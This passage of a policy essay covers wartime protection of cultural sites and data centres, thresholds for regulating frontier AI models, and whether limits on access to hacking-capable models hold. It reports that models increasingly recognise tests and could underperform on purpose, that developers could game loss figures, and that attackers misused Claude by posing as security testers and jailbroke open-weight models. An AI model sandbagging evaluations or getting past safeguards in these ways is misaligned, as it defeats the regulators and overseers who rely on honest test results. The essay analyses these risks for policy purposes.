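A site loses its immunity without a vote if its use makes it a military objective, but only while that use lasts. A cathedral occupied by soldiers, for example, regains its immunity when they leave. The committee can also suspend protection, or cancel it by removing the site from the list, when the site no longer meets one of the three conditions. It may suspend protection for serious military misuse and, exceptionally, cancel it if the misuse continues. It must hear the member states' views before making these decisions. During a battle, therefore,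 an enemy commander is usually the first to judge whether a site has lost its immunity.

### The list in practice

Ukraine had 46 sites on the list by December 2025, according to UNN's *UNESCO added 19 Ukrainian sites to the International List of Cultural Property*. On 1 April 2026 the committee gave 39 Lebanese sites protection, which Mullally (2026) describes as provisional in *Unesco grants enhanced protection to 39 cultural sites in Lebanon*. Lebanon had already received protection for 34 sites in 2024, and accounts differ on whether the 39 include them. UN News' *UNESCO grants ‘enhanced protection’ to cultural heritage sites in the Middle East* (2026) gives Lebanon's total as 39, the most of any country, while Libnanews' *Unesco* (2026) gives it as 73. The higher figure fits better with Lebanon having the most, since Ukraine already had 46.

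Beaufort Castle, a 12th-century crusader fortress in southern Lebanon, shows how protective listing works during conflict. It stands on a steep ridge about 800 metres above sea level, a good defensive position. Palestinian fighters held it during Lebanon's civil war, and Israel then used it as a base until 2000. The National (2026) reports that the castle was among the sites given additional protection during the 2024 war and that it appeared empty in early May 2026.

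Israeli forces captured the castle on 31 May. On the night of 30 July they detonated about 700 tonnes of explosives beneath the ridge, according to ICOMOS Lebanon (2026), the national branch of an international body of heritage experts. The blast registered as equivalent to a magnitude 3.8 earthquake. LiFO's *Λίγες ημέρες μετά την ένταξή του στην UNESCO, το κάστρο Μποφόρ* reports that Israel's stated aim was to destroy underground infrastructure belonging to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. *Outrage as Unesco set to declare IDF-occupied Beaufort Castle ‘endangered’* (Wood, 2026) also describes an extensive Hezbollah tunnel network under the castle.

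If that is right, Hezbollah was breaking the condition on military use, and a promise from the Lebanese government could not stop it. Tunnels under a castle can also hide military use. Even if the site was being used militarily, the Protocol would still have required an attacker to choose methods that minimised damage. ICOMOS Lebanon points to reports that smaller, more precise methods were available and that Israeli forces had used them at the site on 13 July.

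Israel has not joined the Second Protocol, however, so it is bound only by the general rules of the 1954 Convention and other law. The Protocol's criminal provisions also exempt soldiers and nationals of states that have not joined it, unless they serve in a member's forces.

Nobody has been able to measure the damage properly. Lebanon's culture ministry denied online claims that the blast had destroyed the castle but thought damage was possible. *Unesco urged to investigate after Israeli forces trigger explosions* (Geranpayeh, 2026) reports that experts could not assess it during the occupation. *Lebanese officials highlight cultural sites at risk from Israeli attacks* (The National, 2026) reports that the occupation was continuing on 19 August. UNESCO, the UN agency that supports the committee, normally verifies damage by comparing satellite images or sending inspectors. By mid-April it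 had received reports of damage to more than 20 sites in the region and confirmed five.

### When a data centre becomes a target

On 1 March 2026, drones hit three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls this the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centres in a military operation. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) attributes the attacks to Iran and reports that they interrupted banking, payments, transport and food delivery in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

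The law of armed conflict allows attacks on objects only if they are military objectives. CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, a guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, sets out the two-part test. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or disabling it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. When in doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, the attacker must presume that it is civilian.

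A data centre that analyses drone footage for an army during a battle probably meets the first part of the test, while one that only stores the army's old payroll records probably does not. The second part is harder to apply to cloud computing, because the army may be able to switch to another building within minutes. In UNIDIR's view, an attacker should assess the military advantage without counting such backups. This is debatable, since the test depends on the circumstances at the time, and a working backup seems to be one of them.

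UNIDIR found no public information on whether the three Amazon sites were supporting military operations. Buzatu concludes that the public record does not establish that the strikes were lawful and stresses that an attacker must check a target before hitting it.

Suppose one building holds a hospital's patient records and runs an army's targeting software. Under Germany's published position, civilian computer systems can become a military target even if civilians also use them. Costa Rica would judge each computer, cable or router separately where possible, so the army's servers could be a target but the hospital's could not. A drone carrying explosives can't easily hit one rack of servers without damaging the next. Even if the whole building counts as a military objective, the attack is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.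 The hospital therefore matters under both positions, but under Costa Rica's it matters earlier, when deciding which equipment can be a target.

The attacker may also not know that the army is using the data centre. Cloud software moves work between machines and sites as demand changes, and companies hide these movements from outsiders for security and commercial reasons. Buzatu rejects treating every shared data centre as civilian, because that ignores real military use, and treating every one as military, because that discards the presumption that protects civilians.

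### Would the cultural model transfer?

The protective register for data centres described below is a thought experiment that applies the Protocol's rules to them. Neither Buzatu nor UNIDIR proposes one. Buzatu wants armed forces to keep their AI systems on separate infrastructure where feasible, or at least strictly partitioned from civilian systems. She also suggests talks between governments, companies and civil society, modelled on those that produced the Montreux Document on private military contractors. UNIDIR wants governments and technology companies to agree on who is responsible for protecting data centres.

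Listing would give a data centre more legal protection than it has now. Under the general test, a building can become a target because of its purpose, which France takes to include foreseeable military use. A listed building would lose enhanced protection only through actual military use or a committee decision. An enemy could not bomb it merely because the army had signed a contract to move in next month, though the committee could remove it from the list. The duty to give a warning would also suit cloud computing, because the operator could use the time to move a hospital's records or remove the army's software. The army could then move its software elsewhere, which would be a drawback for the attacker, but the Protocol's aim is to end military use of the protected site.

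The condition on importance would have to change, because a company can rebuild a data centre and keep copies of its contents, while nobody can replace a medieval castle. A sensible substitute would be how much civilians depend on the building, for example whether its loss would stop hospitals, emergency calls or payments. The rules would also have to specify whether they protect the data as well as the building. Israel holds that only tangible things count as objects under the law of armed conflict, while Germany and Finland extend protection to civilian data. The difference matters if an enemy deletes patient records without damaging the servers.

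Shared servers are a more serious obstacle. A strict ban on military use would exclude any commercial data centre with an army among its customers. Suppose Model X runs in a building that serves both a hospital and a defence ministry. If both send requests to the same copy of the model, there are no separate military servers to remove. The developer could run a second copy for the ministry at a military site, but this would require extra hardware. South Korea already has a dedicated defence data centre, which Buzatu cites as a useful example. But armed forces buy commercial cloud services because they are often better and quicker to obtain than anything governments can build, so many would resist giving them up.

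Under the Protocol, a state declares that nobody will use a site for military purposes. A government can keep its own army out of a data centre, but it may not know what a foreign army is running there through an ordinary commercial account. The operator knows who its customers are, though not necessarily what they are computing. A credible declaration would therefore need promises from both the state and the operator, with contracts that bind the customers. Beaufort suggests that a state's promise can be weak if the state doesn't control everyone on the site.

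Checking the declaration would be harder still. A satellite can photograph a tank beside a museum, but it can't show what a server is computing. Inspectors would need to see customer contracts, network connections and activity logs, which cloud companies have good reasons to keep private. A tenant could also change what it was running an hour after the inspectors left. It would be much easier to check that a building had no military customers. Protective listing therefore fits a national health service's own data centre better than a large commercial cloud site.

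Such a list would have to exist before a war. The Middle East war of 2026 began on 28 February, and the drones hit Amazon's buildings the next day. Lebanon's emergency listing came 32 days after the war began. Provisional protection granted that late may still help a castle in a long war, but the data centres had already been hit.

Publishing the list could also help an enemy that wanted to hurt civilians. UNIDIR notes that data centres are often the size of small cities and difficult to hide, so their locations would reveal little, but the list would show which ones a country most needs. Removing a building from the list could be just as dangerous, since it might reveal that the army had moved in. Attackers might also treat unlisted buildings as fair targets, even though the presumption of civilian status would still apply to them. The public entry could avoid some of this risk by leaving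 out which hospital depends on a building, since an armed force needs to know only the building's location and protected status to avoid attacking it.

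## Can a threshold pick out the dangerous models?

Supporters of listing AI models disagree about what to measure to identify the dangerous ones. Most proposals use training compute, the results of capability tests, the developer's revenue, or the risk category that the developer gives its own model. Any of these triggers can list a harmless model (a false alarm) or leave out a dangerous one (a miss).

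| Trigger | What it measures | Cost | How a developer could game it | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations spent on training | Low, since developers have the figure | Train a small model on a large one's answers | A huge model with no dangerous skills | An efficient model with dangerous skills |
| Measured capability | Success on a set of tasks | High, since each model needs expert testers | Test the model without good tools, or train it to do badly | A model that does well on tidy tasks and badly on real systems | A model that gets better tools after the test |
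| Developer revenue | Sales in an earlier year | Very low | Delay sales | A rich company with a harmless model | A new company with a strong model and few sales |
| Developer's own category | The developer's judgement under its own rules | Low for the state | Rewrite the rules | A cautious developer, or one that wants publicity | A danger that nobody at the company looked for |

A law can impose heavier duties only when two thresholds are both met, as the state laws do with compute and revenue. That reduces false alarms but increases misses, because the duties don't apply if either measure is below its threshold.

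### Training compute

Because developers plan their training runs in advance, a compute threshold can impose duties before there is a model to test. Developers can also report the number easily from their own records.

The number of models a compute threshold covers is less clear. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and dozens above 10^26. A threshold that moved with the industry would cover far fewer. The 2025 forecast was for 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far.

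These counts depend on guesses, because developers usually keep their compute secret. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally guessed too high. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports his statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum post. A commenter there pointed out that "most" still allows the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to be above the threshold. Even so, Model X, with 2 × 10^26 operations, would cross a threshold that many of the year's leading models stayed below.

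Several developments have weakened the link between training compute and ability. Better software lets a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, which the research group Epoch AI calls software efficiency. A training threshold also leaves out the compute that models such as o1-mini use to answer questions. When a small model is distilled from a large one, a rule that counts only the small model's own training leaves out the operations used to train the large one.

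Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects the link to weaken further. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, as AI makes research on training methods more productive. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development, since companies also use it for experiments and for generating training data. If he is right, a company's total compute might be a better trigger than the compute used to train any one model.

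Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported California's law, and since June 2026 it has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 for large developers, the figure the EU already uses. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. David Sacks objects that Anthropic's draft federal bill, which uses 10^25, would eventually cover much smaller AI startups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The draft also has revenue and spending tests, which would exempt a startup until it grew large, so his objection applies more to a bare compute threshold than to this bill.

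Lowering the threshold fixes the problem only for a while. McKernon and her colleagues recommended in 2024 that a register's threshold be set above existing models but low enough to include the next generation. That works if each generation uses more compute than the one before. If the next generation is stronger but uses less compute, the regulator has to lower the threshold, and each cut brings in more old and harmless models.

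### Tests of what a model can do

A capability test comes closer to measuring what regulators worry about. A hacking benchmark measures how many tasks a model completes, such as finding a flaw in a program or carrying out every step of a simulated break-in. A law that used the result would have to specify how to count completed tasks.

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how the law counts successes. On Anthropic's CyScenarioBench, Claude Opus 5.5 with Red Team Access made five attempts at each of 10 attacks and completed 34 of the 50 trials, or 68%. If a law counted an attack as solved when any of the five attempts worked, the score would be between 70% and 100%, because 34 successes must involve at least seven attacks. If the law required all five attempts to work, the score would be between 0% and 60%. A 65% cut-off would list the model under the first two rules and exempt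 it under the third.

Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds makes sense when a criminal can keep trying without being noticed. A model that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Against an alert defender, an early failure may reveal the attack, so the success rate for a single attempt may be more realistic.

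Test results also depend on the tools a model has. According to RUSI, developers concede that many of their tests are harmless stand-ins for real attacks, and that scores vary with chance and with scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Anthropic reported that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used custom scaffolding and a model anyone could buy to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. Testing that model without similar software could have made it look safer than it was in the group's hands.

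Tests can also overstate a model's ability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while data from OpenAI and Google show that models manage much shorter tasks in the companies' own, messier work. His argument may apply less to hacking tests, because success at hacking is often easier to recognise than success in that work.

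Benchmarks also wear out. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, appeared in 2020, when the best model, GPT-3, got 43.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Random guessing gets 25%, and errors in the questions make it nearly impossible to get much more than 93% honestly. Epoch AI has a method of correcting scores for guessing and ceilings:

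corrected score = (raw score − guessing score) ÷ (maximum score − guessing score)

On MMLU, this gives GPT-3 about 28%, GPT-4 about 90% and GPT-4.1 about 96%. The test could still separate weak models from strong ones in 2020, but by 2025 nearly all leading models scored close to the top. A legal cut-off based on such a test would soon list every new model, and officials could not use it to identify the most dangerous ones.

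Harder tests stay useful for longer but are less precise. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Understanding AI reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If a law applied to models that could do 40-hour tasks, that estimate could not settle whether Claude Opus 4.6 qualified. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, also warns that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

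Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In November 2026 METR published a study of 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. This does not show that models deliberately fail tests of dangerous skills, but a model that recognised such a test could do badly on purpose, and its score would then be a poor basis for exempting it. Testers can make tests more realistic, but this raises the cost and can lead to accidents if the test environment connects to real systems, as the hacking incidents of 2026 showed.

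### The perplexity proposal and Kaplan's reply

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure that is available earlier than most capability tests and is more informative about a model than compute. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next token in text kept out of its training. Models learn to make these predictions from a very large body of text during pretraining, the first stage of their training. The logarithm of perplexity, also known as the loss, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions.

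OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, and the later model about 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, where the probability would be about 50%, but cannot predict what they will be.

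Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor models well enough. This would be an industry standard, not a law, though a regulator could use the same limits as triggers. Perplexity is useful here because developers have tracked it for years, it does not saturate as quickly as exam scores, and they can measure it before the next stage of training. It might also indicate skills that nobody has yet thought to test.

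There may be little time to agree on limits. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732, and at the recent pace the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months.

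Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own losses. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praises loss as a research tool but thinks it has three drawbacks as a limit. One is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Pachocki admits this too. Anthropic's comparison uses AECI, its internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. These are the figures for four OpenAI models, as 机器之心 reports them:

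| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is stronger) | AECI score (higher is stronger) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

No cut-off on loss separates o1 and o3, the two strongest of these four models by AECI score, from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. A rule that listed every model with a loss of 0.89 or less would list GPT-4.5 and exempt both o1 and o3. Raising the cut-off to 0.903 would add o3 but still exempt o1. Raising it to 0.904 would add o1, but also GPT-4o, the weakest of the four. A cut-off on the AECI score at 140 would list o1 and o3, and lowering it to 135 would add GPT-4.5.

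Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were also close on OpenAI's graph, though they came out almost three years apart. Loss has tracked progress better in 2026, but OpenAI's losses have fallen much faster without a matching jump in Epoch AI's index. To explain the gap, METR has hypothesized that models may differ in how well they use a longer answer, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

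Kaplan's next objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse by changing how training ends, adding a second training objective, or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. These changes might leave the finished product just as good, but to lower a capability score, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result. This is a strong argument against a limit based only on loss, though outside assessors with access to the training records could catch some of these tricks.

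The last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which could be riskier because badly designed rewards teach models to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, results improved with each step up in model size, from 3.19 for its smallest current model to 2.67 for its largest (lower is better). Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. There is also evidence for Pachocki's concern that stronger pretraining makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and Kaplan accepts some of it.

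Losses are even harder to compare across companies. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has 0.761, yet they score similarly on AECI, at 179.4 and 176.4. The losses differ so much because each company uses its own test text and its own way of splitting text into tokens. Microsoft could report a figure comparable to OpenAI's, 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, only because it uses OpenAI's tokens and OpenAI let it use the same test text. Microsoft suggests measuring loss per byte of text, which would remove the effect of different tokens, but companies would still need a shared test text that no developer had trained on.

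Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This is more sensible than either number alone, but it doesn't give legislators a single threshold to write into law. Someone would have to decide what to do when the measures conflict, as they do for GPT-4.5.

### Revenue and the developer's own category

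Revenue is easy to check and hard to fake for long, but it is a poor measure of danger. It is more useful for identifying which companies can afford heavy regulatory duties. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so its threshold can also take effect late. If a company earned $300 million in 2026, released a powerful model in February 2027 and earned $3 billion that year, it would not count as a large developer until January 2028. Ziosi includes the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

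The developer's own risk category is based on the best information, because the developer's staff can run the model without safeguards and test models that nobody outside the company has seen. Anthropic's December figures included three unreleased models, and the strongest was well ahead of anything the company sold. A rule based on public evidence would have missed them.

But a developer that writes its own categories can rewrite them. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. He also objects that the company's separate compliance framework has no binding rules on internal use. Amodei answered by listing costly safety steps the company had taken, such as delaying Mythos. These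 steps are evidence of good faith, but they do not prevent the company from changing a category that becomes expensive.

Outside review can make self-classification more credible. METR questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. A law could let developers classify their models first, then require an independent evaluator to confirm any classification below the threshold, because developers have the most reason to get that decision wrong.

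### What hit and miss rates would show

Regulators could settle much of this argument by measuring how often each trigger is right. In a made-up example, six models come out in a year, and a long investigation later finds that three of them could seriously help an attacker.

| Model | Training compute | Score on a hacking test | Dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2 × 10^26 | 70% | Yes |
| A, a video generator | 3 × 10^26 | 5% | No |
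| B | 6 × 10^25 | 60% | Yes |
| C | 3 × 10^25 | 45% | No |
| D | 2 × 10^25 | 15% | No |
| E, trained on B's answers | 4 × 10^24 | 55% | Yes |

A threshold of 10^26 operations lists Model X and the video generator, so it catches one of the three dangerous models and raises one false alarm. Lowering it to 10^25 also catches B, but it lists all three harmless models and still misses E. A cut-off of 50% on the hacking test classifies every model correctly. If E recognised the test and scored only 42%, the regulator would miss it. Lowering the cut-off to 40% would catch E but would also list C.

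A regulator could save money by testing only models above a compute threshold. With thresholds of 10^25 operations and 50% on the test, it would list Models X and B without false alarms, but it would never test E. It could find models like E by testing a random sample of smaller models and any small model that customers or security researchers reported.

The best cut-off also depends on the consequences of listing. If the company only has to fill in a form, a false alarm does little harm, so a register can use a low threshold. If listing delays a release or cuts off foreign customers, a false alarm does much more harm, and the government should want test evidence before it acts.

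To publish real hit and miss rates, a regulator would have to test models on both sides of the threshold, with good tools and several attempts, and record which ones proved dangerous. It would have to judge danger by something other than the test being evaluated, such as skilled attackers working with the model for weeks, or later incidents. Researchers already use a similar method for forecasts. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, backtested six ways of predicting what AI agents can do, including from compute and release date, by comparing the predictions with known results.

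The rates would be imprecise because they would rest on few cases. If a trigger caught two of three dangerous models, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 99%. Regulators in several countries would have to pool their results, or wait some years, before they could confidently rank the triggers. Meanwhile, they could publish each mistake, which would at least show whether the misses were mostly small, efficient models.

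Even for the classified US benchmark, error rates could be published without revealing the questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA both sets that standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the agency is equipped to catch errors. It suggests having federally funded research centres assess the standard independently, since they already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity.

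## Do limits on access hold?

Even if a threshold identified every dangerous model, restricting access to those models would improve safety only until other people could get the same abilities elsewhere. Suppose a developer offers Model X only to vetted security teams. Those teams have an advantage until criminals can download a model that is equally good at hacking. Criminals could catch up sooner by getting past Model X's safeguards, lying about who they are or stealing an account.

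### The gap between open and closed models

For each major open-weight release, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a proprietary model on public sale first scored as well on a general index of ability to when the open weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models on 3 December, when it was 93 days behind. Dborin, in *Prediction*, had forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier that day, so extrapolating the trend is risky.

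These figures are only a rough guide to how long a restriction on a hacking model lasts, because they measure general ability and count from the date a closed model goes on public sale. Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview from April, two months before the public got Fable 5. Ergo matched Fable 5's score in December. A defender's head start can therefore be longer than the published gap.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on long simulated attacks on company networks. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and almost seven on the long attacks. Open-weight models released during most of 2025 had been 6 to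 10 months behind. The US testing office, CAISI (2026), also judged GLM-5.2 similar in hacking ability to a closed model released four months earlier.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it six to seven months behind on hacking. The National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

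| Who measured | What they measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by 3 December |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| NIST | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

An average can hide a wider gap on the hardest attacks. AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web page code. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. GLM-5.3 came closer on at least one measure, producing working attacks in 12% of attempts in Anthropic's tests, against 14% for Mythos. But in tests by the security firm Irregular,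 GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

Several biases affect these estimates. Irregular examined successful flaw-finding runs by GLM-5.3 and found that code the model recalled from memory contributed to roughly 80% of them, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*, so the model may do worse on unfamiliar software. Similarly, the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 on public ones. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so its figures probably understate their ability slightly.

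Hardware requirements slow attackers somewhat. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Mozilla report in which Kimi K3's recommended setup has 64 or more AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top one. However, criminals can rent larger machines, and smaller models are improving. In *a year to fix security*, the blogger jyn calculates that the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash runs on equipment costing $5,000 to $15,000.

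### What Moonshot's filtering achieved

Developers of open-weight models can try to keep dangerous skills out of the model itself. Moonshot removed hacking material from the text and practice tasks it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general programming material. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting security flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. It still did better than its predecessor.

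The filter removed about a tenth of the measured skill. Programming and hacking overlap so much that a model trained to write and repair code seems to learn most of what the test requires. The result is still useful to defenders if Moonshot keeps to its aim of not releasing weights that push hacking ability beyond the existing frontier, because closed models would then always reach each level of ability first. But that aim allows Moonshot to release weights that match the frontier, and restricting access to a closed model stops working once open weights match it.

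Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks while vetted security partners examined the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That may be enough time to find out how dangerous a model is, but few organisations can fix their software that quickly.

The Chinese government may also slow the spread. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools that find flaws. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so if the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, they could lengthen defenders' head start more than any American list could.

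### Copying by distillation

Distillation can help a developer catch up faster. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported.

Reuters then reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, which carries the report, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2024 picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them to make 10,750 bilingual training examples, and used these to further train an Alibaba model. A handful of ordinary accounts could collect 5,000 answers, so a developer would struggle to notice copying on that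 scale.

People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi thinks that Moonshot clearly distilled Claude but that this is far from the full explanation, and attributes many of Kimi K3's gains to its size. Stopping distillation would lengthen the head start considerably if the official is right, but if the others are right, Chinese developers would still catch up somewhat later.

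Distillation also copies only what the stronger model outputs. A rival without a Mythos account cannot collect Mythos's answers about hacking, and Fable blocks most such requests. This may partly explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on the hardest attacks, and The Decoder also raises distillation as a possible explanation. Limits on access therefore seem to slow the spread of hacking skill, but they do not stop it, because a rival that learns programming from Fable also gains some of that skill.

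### Safeguards, false identities and theft

Users get past the safeguards on both closed and open models. The developer of a closed model can respond, as Anthropic did after the failure in Fable 5 that led to the June export order. AISI notes that users can often easily undo an open-weight model's training to refuse harmful requests. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a consultant at GuidePoint Security saw hackers on Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them.

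The best-documented misuse involves a closed model, Claude, which a Chinese state-sponsored group used in a 2025 hacking operation. The attackers posed as cybersecurity staff carrying out a test, according to UNIAN's *Розробники чат-бота Claude заявили про першу у світі кібератаку за допомогою ШІ*. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning the targets, according to SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025).

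There is little public evidence that formal vetting has failed. The 2025 attackers used an ordinary product and did not have to prove their identity to the standard Anthropic now requires for its higher tiers. The closest case is Albergotti's report that US officials suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos, but nobody has confirmed this. There is even less public evidence about approved users reselling access or about theft of a restricted model's weights. Companies have good reasons not to disclose either, so the lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring. Smugglers already resell restricted chips, and access to a model is easier to pass on because the buyer needs only a password or someone willing to relay questions.

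The risk of a leak grows with the number of approved users. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance every month of losing control of an account. Over a year, a programme with 50 organisations would have a 45% chance of at least one loss, and a programme with 200 would have a 91% chance. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but a programme that admits enough defenders to be useful will probably lose control of some accounts.

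When accounts are stolen, developers can limit the damage by watching for unusual activity and closing those accounts. Stolen weights would be much worse, because the thief could run the model without safeguards indefinitely. The thief would have the same access as if the developer had published the weights, and the developer might not know about the theft.

### A head start, counted in months

A restriction helps a particular organisation if the organisation repairs its software before attackers get an equally good model:

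time to spare = lag − (time to find flaws + time to fix them + time to install the fixes)

Suppose the company gives Model X to vetted defenders on 1 March. Attackers can download an equivalent on 1 July if open-weight models are four months behind, or on 1 October if they are seven months behind. The table uses these two lags, the lowest and highest in AISI's estimate, and a ten-month lag, the highest in the estimate from private benchmarks. The repair times are invented.

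| | Browser maker | Hospital software firm | Power grid operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find and confirm flaws | ½ month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Write and test fixes | ½ month | 2 months | 2 months |
| Install them everywhere | 1 month | 3 months | 9 months |
| Total | 2 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| If the lag is 4 months | 2 to spare | 2 short | 8 short |
| If the lag is 7 months | 5 to spare | 1 to spare | 5 short |
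| If the lag is 10 months | 8 to spare | 4 to spare | 2 short |

Under every estimate, the browser maker benefits and the grid operator does not. If the operator installed fixes in four months instead of nine, it would gain as much as if every rival developer held back for another five months. jyn similarly argues that, in real systems, finding flaws has become cheap but critical equipment often needs a technician on site or a carefully staged update. jyn wants governments to pay for that work and set deadlines for it.

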